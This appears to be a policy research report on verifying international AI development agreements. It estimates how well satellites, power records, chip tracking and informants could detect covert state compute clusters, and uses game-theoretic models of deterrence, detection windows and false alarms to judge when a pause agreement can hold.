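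In August 1990, Iraq ordered a crash effort to extract enriched uranium from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors checked the fuel about twice a year, and Iraq planned to exploit the gap between visits. It aimed to have a bomb by the following April, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

The IAEA also sets error targets for its statistical tests of declared material. The false alarm probability should usually be at most 5%, and the chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material should be 90%. These targets imply a likelihood ratio of 18. They are design goals for material that inspectors can count, and don't measure the chance of finding a plant that a state never declared.

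An AI agreement could set deadlines in the same way, based on how long a set of chips would need for a forbidden training run. In training, an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in three days. Inspectors could not visit often enough to catch such a run in progress, so declared clusters would need continuous monitoring.

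### What could reveal a hidden cluster

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well different detection methods work as facilities get smaller. The table combines its findings with the time each facility would need to reach two proposed limits at the speed given above. The lower limit comes from the MIRI draft, and the higher one from two other proposals the paper reviews.

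| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from above | Data centers of at least this power worldwide | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | – | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 1 month | 79 years |
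| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 10 months | 790 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners don't try to hide them. The chances of detection drop sharply below that size. If an owner does try to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the larger size difficult to conceal.

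These results make the choice of limit crucial. If the danger begins at 10^27 operations, a site too small to notice would need most of a century to reach that level. If the limit is 10^24, the same site could exceed it within a month. The lower limit is safer if states obey it, but thousands of ordinary-looking buildings could then be in violation.

Satellites can photograph a state's territory without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that level. The researchers who built the sample knew where the data centers were, and nobody had tried to disguise them, so the test does not measure how well the classifier would detect a covert program.

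Tracking construction at a known site is easier than finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data center in the United Arab Emirates with its owner's statements. In April 2025 the company announced the steel structures were complete, but images showed parts of the foundations were still missing. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at an xAI site where the permits covered 15. But both sites were already public knowledge. Images show little about what happens inside a finished building, and the Federation considers them poorly suited to finding unknown data centers.

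Electricity records could expose a building that looks ordinary from above. A training cluster draws steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. U.S. officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, some using up to 500 MW. If analysts wrongly flagged 1% of data centers, they would have about 13 false leads among 1,325 centers, or 300 among 30,000, before counting other industries. Utilities would also have to hand over their records, and a covert program could stay out of those records by generating its own power.

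**Chip accounting** relies on a narrow supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers. This should work well for new chips. The main gap is chips sold before an agreement starts. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and located the facilities housing 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

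Export controls are a real test of chip accounting because smugglers are trying to evade them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. It estimates the true total at 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. Investigators have therefore documented about 45% of the smuggled computing power if the median estimate is right, and less than a fifth if the highest is right.

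Searches of public records find far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for a total of $1.7 million. It also traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, which would be about 440 chips at the same average price. A covert state program would leave even fewer purchase records. But inspectors with legal access to the manufacturers' records could see much more than outside researchers.

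**Insiders** have been important in exposing past programs. A defector exposed the Soviet program, another told inspectors about Iraq's enrichment machines in 1991, and exiles revealed Natanz. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews would also be effective for AI. But a smaller site employs fewer people who could talk. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with a staff of 50 and nearly 100% with a staff of 1,000. Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. One of the main sources for the 2003 claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories had invented the story.

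Signals intelligence captures a program's communications, but most of the distinctive traffic in AI training stays inside the building. Sensors placed nearby can also pick up vibration from cooling equipment, even underground. Because they have to be close, they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

Combining detection methods helps if their errors differ. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests pairing satellite images and public information, such as news reports and social media posts, with inspections of suspect sites. It also suggests adopting the IAEA's practice of checking a building's design for hidden rooms, to stop a declared data center from concealing an undeclared one.

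A secret program may become harder to detect over time. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could technically hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only in demanding conditions. The project would be easiest to notice early, while a few factories were making the pressure vessels and specialized ships were laying the power cables. Afterward, inspectors would rely mainly on spotting maintenance visits and listening with underwater microphones. On land, too, construction is easier to see than operation.

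This undermines the earlier assumption of a constant detection rate. Suppose inspectors either find a site while it is being built, before it brings any gain, or never find it. The threat of ending the agreement then deters the builder only if the chance of early discovery is at least g/(π + g), where g is the temptation to cheat and π is the agreement's yearly value. This threshold is 50% when g equals π and 91% when g is ten times π. It does not depend on how patient the builder is.

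### Why estimates of hidden compute differ

A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's estimate that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is higher than the MIRI team's guess of 10,000 to 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents.

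Part of the difference is timing. For 1.5 million to fall within that range, the world's stock would have to exceed 100 million H100-equivalents, several times the number Epoch AI counted. Plan A's estimate also assumes a competent Chinese effort with a year to prepare, and it counts everything China could obtain before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The parties to an agreement can respond to weaker evidence, for example by sending inspectors.

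The post's author says that the 1.5 million figure does not account for later detection, and that members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert programs. Koopmanschap and Barten instead rely on public research, and acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. All these estimates are about how much could be hidden, so using them to estimate a detection lag also requires guessing how long the search would take.

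Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's view that investigators could track down 98.5% of chips and that a program using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A lack of computing power cannot explain so long a delay, because at the speed used above, 1.5 million H100s could complete a run of 10^27 operations in 19 days. The estimate must therefore depend on how much research the covert program would still need to reach superintelligence, which is harder to verify than the number of chips.

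### Smaller sites, better algorithms and declared data centers

A covert program can spread its chips across several sites. In 2025 the newsletter Import AI described a training method, Streaming DiLoCo, that reduces the bandwidth needed between sites by a factor of about 100. Developers had already used an earlier version to train a model with 10 billion parameters across separate locations. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together do a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor quite small data centers.

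Splitting a program also gives inspectors more chances to find part of it. Suppose a single site with 10,000 chips has a 90% chance of being discovered in a year. Splitting it into ten sites of 1,000 chips would lower the chance of any discovery only if each site had less than a 21% chance, assuming independent discoveries. Evidence from satellite images and electricity records suggests that the chance for each small site could well be lower than that. Discovering one site might also prove only a minor violation if nothing there led to the others.

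Better algorithms make a secret program easier to hide by reducing the computing power a dangerous model requires. If the requirement fell by two thirds each year, a task that now takes 10,000 chips would take 1,000 after about two years and 100 after about four. Satellites can usually identify a facility that holds 10,000 chips, but 100 would fit in a single shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden facilities to fail before other parts of a verification system, because chip tracking and monitoring inside declared sites depend less on a facility's size.

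People disagree about how fast this will happen. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one reader predicted that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, in which case limits on chips would also slow progress in algorithms. Plan A restricts algorithmic research but lets computing power grow, on the grounds that ideas spread to covert programs and chips don't. Critics would rather restrict chips, since a large stock of them could quickly go to forbidden research if the deal collapsed.

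Verifying limits on research would require different evidence from chip counts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 possible mechanisms and groups them into four categories: covert projects, declared organizations, declared chips and the general spread of the technology. A few researchers with a new idea leave no heat signature, so verifying this part of an agreement would probably depend more on human sources.

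A state could also cheat inside its declared data centers, as Iraq did at Tuwaitha. This could matter more than hidden sites. If monitoring failed for just 1% of 20 million chips, it would miss 200,000, twice as many as in the undersea cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic here because inspectors would know where the chips were and could cut the power if doubts remained. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about telling permitted from forbidden work while the chips are running. Power readings alone probably would not be enough, and rerunning a sample of the declared work requires computers that both sides trust.

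One of their more promising ideas is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside, so they could answer users' questions but not take part efficiently in a large training run. Daley points out, however, that models can gain new abilities without new training by using more computing power when they answer a question. An agreement that monitored only training would miss this progress, just as the INF Treaty's exception for fixed launchers hid the purpose of Russia's tests.

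### Can rivals see enough to deter each other?

Some strategists think states don't need a treaty to deter a rival from rushing to build superintelligence. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power sabotages any rival project that threatens to give its owner dominance. This works only if rivals can tell when a project poses that threat.

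AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states often could not judge a rival's progress. Chips and data centers are imperfect signs of progress, since a new algorithm can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers said they were surprised. Intelligence services might also be unable to follow progress that is too fast or spread over too many laboratories. Spying to judge a rival's progress may look the same as stealing its technology, so monitoring could itself raise tensions.

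The critique describes two possible errors. China might buy chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might attack because it mistook the purchases for a rush to build superintelligence. Or the United States might miss a new kind of model and respond too late. If each side expected the other to strike on weak evidence, both would have a reason to strike first.

According to the critique, Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the need to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones, but they consider espionage and sabotage relatively easy and expect AI to help with verification later. Their optimism has some support. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found attackers could steal or spy on models in leading data centers and cheaply disable the sites for months. Daley also considers a large training run fairly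 visible because it takes so many chips and so much power and coordination.

The evidence in TIME's article supports deterrence against open projects more than against covert programs, because access to a known data center does not help a spy find an unknown one. DeepSeek's success is not a clear example of a secret program going undetected, since the company was not violating an agreement or hiding its existence. Analysts may have had the means to observe it and still underestimated it.

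An agreement with clear limits would make observation easier than under MAIM, because inspectors would only have to establish that an undeclared cluster existed, while a state relying on sabotage must judge how close its rival is to superintelligence. The agreement would still need good intelligence. IFP, the think tank that proposed preparing verification measures, has urged American agencies to develop their own ways to monitor AI computing power.

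One side would probably be easier to observe than the other. The critique describes American laboratories as easier to penetrate, and Chinese firms as better protected by their ties to the state. If so, a covert American program would take less time to detect than a Chinese one, and the agreement would have to deter the state that was harder to observe. More intrusive inspections could narrow the difference, but they would also reveal more secrets.

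### Plausible values for the models

The historical cases suggest a detection rate of about 12% a year for large weapons programs. For a concealed AI cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range of 10% to 60% a year seems reasonable, which means an average delay before detection of roughly one to ten years if the rate stays constant. The 60% rate assumes tracked chips, inspections and protection for whistleblowers, while the 10% rate assumes little more than the intelligence governments had in the past.

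The false alarm rate depends on how suspicions are handled. If inspectors visited doubtful sites before anyone made an accusation, false findings serious enough to end an agreement might occur in 1% to 5% of years. Dividing the range for detection by these rates gives likelihood ratios from 2 to 60. If a bad finding leads both states to race, the agreement could then survive a temptation to cheat worth 1 to 59 times its yearly value, provided the states were patient enough. Because this range is so wide, whether an agreement is possible could depend on the quality of the inspectorate.

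| Quantity | Situation | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag L | Past weapons programs that others eventually found | 2 to 14 years | Measured from approximate dates in four selected cases |
| Detection lag L | AI site above 10 MW, not concealed | Months to 2 years | Judgment, based on satellite tests and construction times |
| Detection lag L | Concealed AI site, 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 to 10 years | Judgment |
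| Detection lag L | AI site of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer | Many years, perhaps forever | Judgment |
| Response delay, added to L | Past weapons programs | Months to 5 years | Measured in the same four cases |
| Detection rate q | Known data centers above 10 MW in satellite images | Close to 100% per image | Measured, but without concealment |
| Detection rate q | Smuggled chips that investigators have documented | About 20% to nearly 100% in total, median 45% | Documented cases measured, total estimated |
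| Detection rate q | Concealed AI site, 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10% to 60% a year | Judgment |
| Detection rate q | AI site of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer | Below 10% a year | Judgment |
| False alarm rate p | IAEA tests of declared nuclear material | At most 5% per test | Design target |
| False alarm rate p | Suspicion that justifies a visit to an AI site | Close to 100% a year | Judgment, based on the number of similar buildings |
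| False alarm rate p | False finding that survives a visit and ends the agreement | 1% to 5% a year | Judgment |

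## When a secret program can win before it is caught

In every calculation so far, states that discover a covert program can still punish it, even if they are ten years late, but they could not do so after a breakout. If B used its secret lead to disarm A, or to stay ahead for good, A would have nothing left to withhold, and B would know this before it started.

### Why patience stops helping

Let D be the chance that others find B's program before it succeeds. If they do, the agreement ends and B gets the open-race payoff of zero from then on. If they don't, B gains a permanent advantage worth W per year. Assume for simplicity that the program takes so little time that payoffs along the way hardly matter. Complying is then worth π/r and cheating is worth (1 − D)W/r. The discount rate r cancels, and B complies only if

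D ≥ 1 − π/W.

With π = 2 and W = 20, others need at least a 90% chance of finding the program in time. In the yearly game with perfect observation, a state that could get 20 by cheating for a year still complied if it was patient enough, with δ at least 0.9. Here the 90% chance is needed no matter how patient B is, because the prize lasts as long as the agreement it replaces.

Patience can even make cheating more attractive. If the program needs three years, a government that discounts at 30% a year values the prize at 41% of its full worth when the program starts, while one that discounts at 5% values it at 86%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites an earlier version of this idea from Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas, who showed in 2000 that two sides can fight without any misunderstanding between them, because an advantage won today also brings benefits later.

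The argument depends on the advantage being permanent. Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, considers it far from obvious that the winner of a race would gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. Suppose A could catch up after five years, after which both would get zero. At a discount rate of 5%, B's prize would be worth 88, compared with 40 for complying, so to deter B, A would still need a 55% chance of finding the program in time. At a discount rate of 1%, the prize would be worth 98, compared with 200 for complying, so B would comply even if its program were certain to stay hidden.

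In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) make a related change to the repeated game. In each round, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game. Until then, the countries collect ordinary returns from their AI research. Grim trigger can sustain the baseline pace if AGI is unlikely in any single round, because the countries then expect many more rounds of returns.

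Suppose the ordinary returns equal the yearly payoffs used earlier (2 each if both countries hold back, 3 for a lone accelerator and 0 if both accelerate). Suppose also that reaching AGI first is worth 100 more than coming second, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. If an accelerated AGI also lowers both countries' payoffs by 5, cooperation holds only while the chance of AGI is below about 30% per round. But the model assumes that accelerating does not make AGI arrive sooner and that the other country sees the acceleration after one round, and a covert program would probably violate both assumptions.

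Folk theorems for games with changing conditions usually exclude permanent victories. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, require that no single player can prevent the game from returning to an earlier state. They explain that without this condition the game may hardly be a repeated game, because one can describe any one-shot game as the first period of a longer game that then moves permanently to a second state.

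One theorem does allow permanent victories. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, give the example of a firm whose breakthrough captures a market for good. They let the players act more and more often while the chance of a breakthrough per year stays the same. Cheating for one short period then hardly affects who wins, so the others have time to respond. However, the payoffs the players can achieve depend on the current state, so a breakthrough can leave the loser permanently worse off. The theorem also assumes that a short period yields evidence as good as a long one, which would not hold for electricity records.

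### Detection before a deadline

If the advantage is decisive, the others have to respond within the response window, w, the period in which a finding can still prevent that advantage. Under discounting, punishment gradually lost its force as the lag grew, and the effective discount factor measured this loss. With a deadline, a response is equally effective at any point in the window and useless after it closes.

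This changes the effect of an unpredictable lag. Under discounting, a lag equally likely to be one year or nine deterred better than a fixed five-year lag. The table shows how often each kind of lag leads to a response in time.

| Lag | Response in time if w is 6 years | Response in time if w is 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 years | 100% | 0% |
| 1 year or 9, equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| Constant detection rate, 5 years on average | 70% | 45% |

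An unpredictable detection lag helps an inspectorate that is usually too slow to catch programs within the window, but one that normally finds them well within it would want its lag to vary as little as possible. If the detection rate is constant, the average lag must be less than 43% of the window to keep the chance of escape below 10%. For a one-year window, that is about five months.

### Gan's agreement game

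Gan applies this reasoning to an agreement to pause AI development. For a planned 36 months, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop research that makes AI more capable. They continue safety research, and their stocks of chips keep growing. Either country could secretly resume capability research.

Each country can end up with one of four payoffs.

| What happens | Symbol | Payoff |
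|---|---|---|
| The country breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | T | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | R | 1.0 |
| The country keeps pausing while its rival advances | S | 0.6 |

Gan values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at 4. Each country expects half the control, worth 2, under an agreement or in a race. A catastrophe would destroy all this value, and its probability is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan chose the values for illustration and says no evidence guides those for survival and control.

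The leader proposes a level of monitoring, which the follower can accept or refuse. If it refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring and then decides whether to pause or advance in secret. Monitoring reveals a secret advance at an average rate of m findings per month. If a finding comes within the window, the other country can restart its own program, and both countries get R. The chance that no finding comes in time is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

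e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R.

Taking logarithms gives the deterrence condition:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

In the report's earlier terms, C − R is the cooperation payoff π and T − C is the temptation g, both counted here for the whole block of play instead of per year. The condition becomes mw ≥ ln(1 + g/π). Under discounting, the longest tolerable lag came from a similar expression, rL ≤ ln(1 + π/g), but the condition here depends on the detection rate instead of the discount rate.

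With Gan's payoffs, ξ is 0.383. The follower initially needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, so monitoring must produce at least 0.032 findings per month to deter cheating. At that rate, the average time to a finding is 31 months, and the chance of a finding within the 12 months is only 32%. This is enough to deter because a 68% chance of a payoff of 3.2 and a 32% chance of 1.0 average out at 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying.

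For the same reason, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. It might cheat because it valued control more than its rivals had assumed, or because a leader acted recklessly. Gan notes that limiting the success rate itself requires more monitoring. To keep the rate below 10% with a 12-month window, monitoring would have to produce 0.19 findings per month, six times as many as deterrence requires.

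The threat to restart also has to be credible. After a finding, the other country gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it restarts. But if racing carried a high enough risk of catastrophe, a country might prefer to let its rival win.

Finally, both countries must be willing to pay for monitoring. Cooperation brings each of them 1.5 more than a race, and monitoring costs each of them 27m. They will therefore accept at most 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings per month. Setting this equal to ξ/w gives 6.89 months as the shortest window with which an agreement can hold, which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, the countries could still deter each other, but both would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

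### Why the window shrinks during a pause

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because most of its progress comes from copying the leader. In Gan's calibration, 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leading country. Diffusion closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. The follower therefore has to close the last part of the gap mainly through its own research.

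Gan shows that if research speed is constant, this catch-up time is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times the original lead, where u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its initial progress from its own research. If diffusion supplies 80% of the initial progress, u is 4 and catching up takes about twice the original lead. If diffusion supplies none, catching up takes as long as the original lead, which is six months here.

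Both countries' AI capabilities stay fixed during the pause, but their computing power grows. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret program that starts later therefore has more computing power and takes less time to catch up. This leaves less time to detect it, so findings must be more frequent, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Equivalent chance of a finding per year | Payoff from cooperation after paying for monitoring |
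|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 32% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 36% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 41% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 48% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 55% | 0.70 |

A race has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months. The required annual chances of a finding all lie within the 10% to 60% that seemed plausible for a large concealed cluster, but most are in the upper half of that range.

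How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, it can hold until month 31.8, when too little of the pause is left for a breakout to succeed. At twice the cost, it can never start. Support ends in month 10.9 either if the leader needs two months to restart its program after a finding or if computing power doubles every three months. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

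Plan A's pause would last five years, well past all of these dates. Plan A also lets computing power grow, and in Gan's model that growth shortens the window. Freezing the number of chips would keep the window at 12 months, which supports the critics who would rather restrict chips than algorithmic research. But a freeze would also give up the peaceful uses of the extra chips, a loss that is not included in the model.

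### Rivals that are nearly equal

The main example has a clear leader and a follower that depends on it. Gan also considers rivals that are closer together, keeping the same payoffs and monitoring costs.

| Follower or rival | Window at the start, in months | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
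| Six months behind, as much computing power as the leader, no diffusion | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Equal, and a nine-month lead is decisive | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

A follower with the leader's computing power needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The countries would not pay for that much monitoring at its original cost. At half that cost, the critical window is 3.45 months and an agreement could at least begin.

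If the countries are exactly equal, a secret program puts the cheat ahead on its first day. Deterrence is then possible only if a small lead is harmless. Gan therefore asks how large a lead must be to be decisive, measured in months of progress at full speed from the start of the pause. A 12-month lead initially takes 12 months to build. A year into the pause, research is twice as fast and the same lead takes only seven months.

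The leader faces the same temptation. Gan's main example keeps the window for catching a cheating leader at 12 months throughout the pause. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, and 12 months of progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, support ends in month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

Unequal prospects in a race can shorten or lengthen the agreement, depending on which country's breakout leaves less time to respond. After the start of the pause, that is the follower's breakout. If the leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from a breakout, and support for the agreement ends in month 10.8. At 60%, it ends in month 2.9. At 45%, the follower has more to gain from cooperating, and the agreement can last until month 25.7.

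### How much the result owes to the chosen payoffs

A breakout worth 3.2 is only 28% better than cooperation, which seems low for an advantage that would settle the contest between two great powers. Suppose T, the value of a breakout, is 16 and the other payoffs stay the same. The chance of escape must then be at most 1.5/15, or 10%, to deter cheating. The required rate of findings at the start of the pause rises from 0.032 to 0.19 per month, more than three times the rate the countries would pay for. The critical window becomes 41 months, which is longer than the pause. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by 71% for an agreement to start.

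However, the result depends on why a breakout is worth so much. If control of AI is worth 20 instead of 4, T rises to 16, but half the control is also worth more. C becomes 9.7 and R becomes 5.8. Cooperation is then worth 3.9 more than a race, so the countries would pay for much more monitoring. The critical window is 6.7 months, slightly shorter than in Gan's example, and the agreement lasts about a month longer.

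With Gan's probabilities of catastrophe, the tolerated chance of escape cannot fall below 30%, no matter how much a government values control. The 10% case requires the value of control to grow more than in proportion to the government's share of it. A government might value control this way if having all of it meant permanent safety from its rival, while having half meant permanent danger.

The outcome also depends on the assumed probabilities of catastrophe, which are milder in the game than in the scenario from which Gan takes the speed of AI progress. In that scenario, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and a completed 36-month pause followed by further development carries 2.3%. At these values, the leader would initially rather let the follower win than restart the race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous,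 so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. If a race carries a risk of only 28%, the countries gain so little from cooperation that support ends in month 0.1.

Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive, but this does not follow from the model of AI progress. In the calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full 36 months does move ahead, but it then slows down because it has nobody to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. The follower therefore gains a decisive advantage only if it can use its temporary lead before then, for example by sabotaging the leader's data centers.

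The game covers a single block of play, in which a country that starts cheating cannot stop or be punished later. Gan solves it separately for each date, assuming that the pause would otherwise run its full course. But governments that had read the analysis would expect the agreement to fail around month 19. A follower that started cheating in month 12 would then have only seven months before the leader resumed, less than the 8.6 months it needed to catch up, but it would enter the new race with a head start. The leader would have a similar reason to start early, and the model includes neither incentive. Gan expects repeated renewals to make cooperation easier, which seems right if both sides expect to renew the agreement but doubtful if both expect it to lapse.

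### Adding false alarms

Gan's game has no false findings. Gan acknowledges that including them would require a richer model and could make cooperation harder. A simple extension suggests how much harder.

Let innocent causes produce findings at a rate of 1% a month throughout the 36 months, and let each false finding restart the race. Two compliant countries then complete the pause only 70% of the time. Cooperation is worth 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1.0, or about 2.05, which is 1.05 more than a race. A false alarm can also interrupt a real breakout by luck, so with a 12-month window the deterrence condition becomes

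e^(−12(m + 0.01)) × 2.2 ≤ 1.05.

The required rate of true findings rises from 0.032 to about 0.052 per month, while the highest rate the countries would accept falls from 0.056 to 0.039. Because the required rate is now above that limit, the countries would refuse the agreement on the first day.

This version is too harsh in treating a false alarm in month 35 as no less harmful than one in the first month, but too lenient in leaving out the extra false alarms that more monitoring would probably produce. On these assumptions, the agreement can start only if the chance of a false alarm restarting the race is below about 0.6% a month, or 7% a year. The 1% to 5% a year that seemed plausible for findings that survive an inspection visit is below this limit. But at 2.5% a year, the critical window is already 8.6 months, and the follower's window shrinks to that length about a year into the pause.

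The visits that rule out false alarms also use up part of the window. A visit that takes two months to arrange and carry out has the effect of a two-month delay in restarting, which brings the end of support forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Arranging the visit to the North Korean tunnels took more than two months. Inspectors would need the right to enter a suspected site within days.

### Would near-real-time verification be enough?

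Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more optimistic in *Part III* of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. These would be secure processors attached to AI chips, able to prove to outsiders what the chips are computing. If states could verify compliance almost in real time, a cheat would have to complete a decisive action extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. They do not find such a rapid action particularly plausible at present.

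They support the argument with a small model of two rival powers. Cooperation is worth 1, and both losing a race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. A country complies if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first defector wins < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, deterrence works only if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. Fast detection would keep this chance close to 50%, because the other side would start racing almost immediately.

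We can express the condition as a chance of detection. Suppose that if others detect a cheater in time, it has an even chance of winning the race that follows, and that otherwise it wins unless there is a catastrophe.

| Value of winning relative to cooperation | Detection needed if a race has a 10% risk of catastrophe | Detection needed if the risk is 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15% | None |
| 1.5 | 52% | 1% |
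| 2 | 89% | 51% |
| 2.5 | Even 100% is not enough | 81% |
| 3 | Even 100% is not enough | Even 100% is not enough |

At a 10% risk of catastrophe, faster detection no longer helps once winning is worth more than about 2.2 times as much as cooperation, because each country would then rather race openly than cooperate. Aarne and Petrie estimate that winning would be worth 2 to 10 times as much as cooperation to states that value territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and about as much as cooperation to states that mainly want to keep what they have. They choose 1.5 times as a reasonable compromise and acknowledge that their result is quite sensitive to this choice. They note that states would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI, which makes defection more tempting than in their model.

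Fast verification would be most useful for declared chips. If B switched its declared data centers to forbidden research and A learned of it within a day, even a window of a few weeks would give A enough time to respond, provided it could restart its own program quickly. Restarting could take longer if the chips enforced the rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that evaded such restrictions could build a lead while its rivals' chips were still locked.

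The secure processors cannot report on chips that lack them. Aarne and Petrie list hidden stockpiles of such chips as a threat to the system. They propose looking for them with registries of factories, chips and data centers, and with help from intelligence agencies. The detection lag for these chips could still be years.

But hidden programs are also smaller, which gives the other side more time. By Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, a program six months behind with 1% of the leader's computing power would need about 24 months to catch up, even if its hidden stock of chips grew as fast as the leader's. If the stock did not grow, it would need more than four years. Learning from the leader would shorten this considerably. In Gan's main example, the follower catches up in 12 months, though it does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's chips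 could support.

If the chance of detection is between 10% and 60% a year, the total chance over a window of 12 to 24 months is between 10% and 84%. Deterrence in Gan's example requires a 32% chance, so it could succeed or fail within this range. If a breakout were worth 16 and nothing else changed, deterrence would require 90%, which is more than the 84% from the most optimistic combination.

### When the danger of racing deters

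Patience also helps in another model of technology races, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh (2026). Two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firms pace themselves, they advance together at the speed of safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

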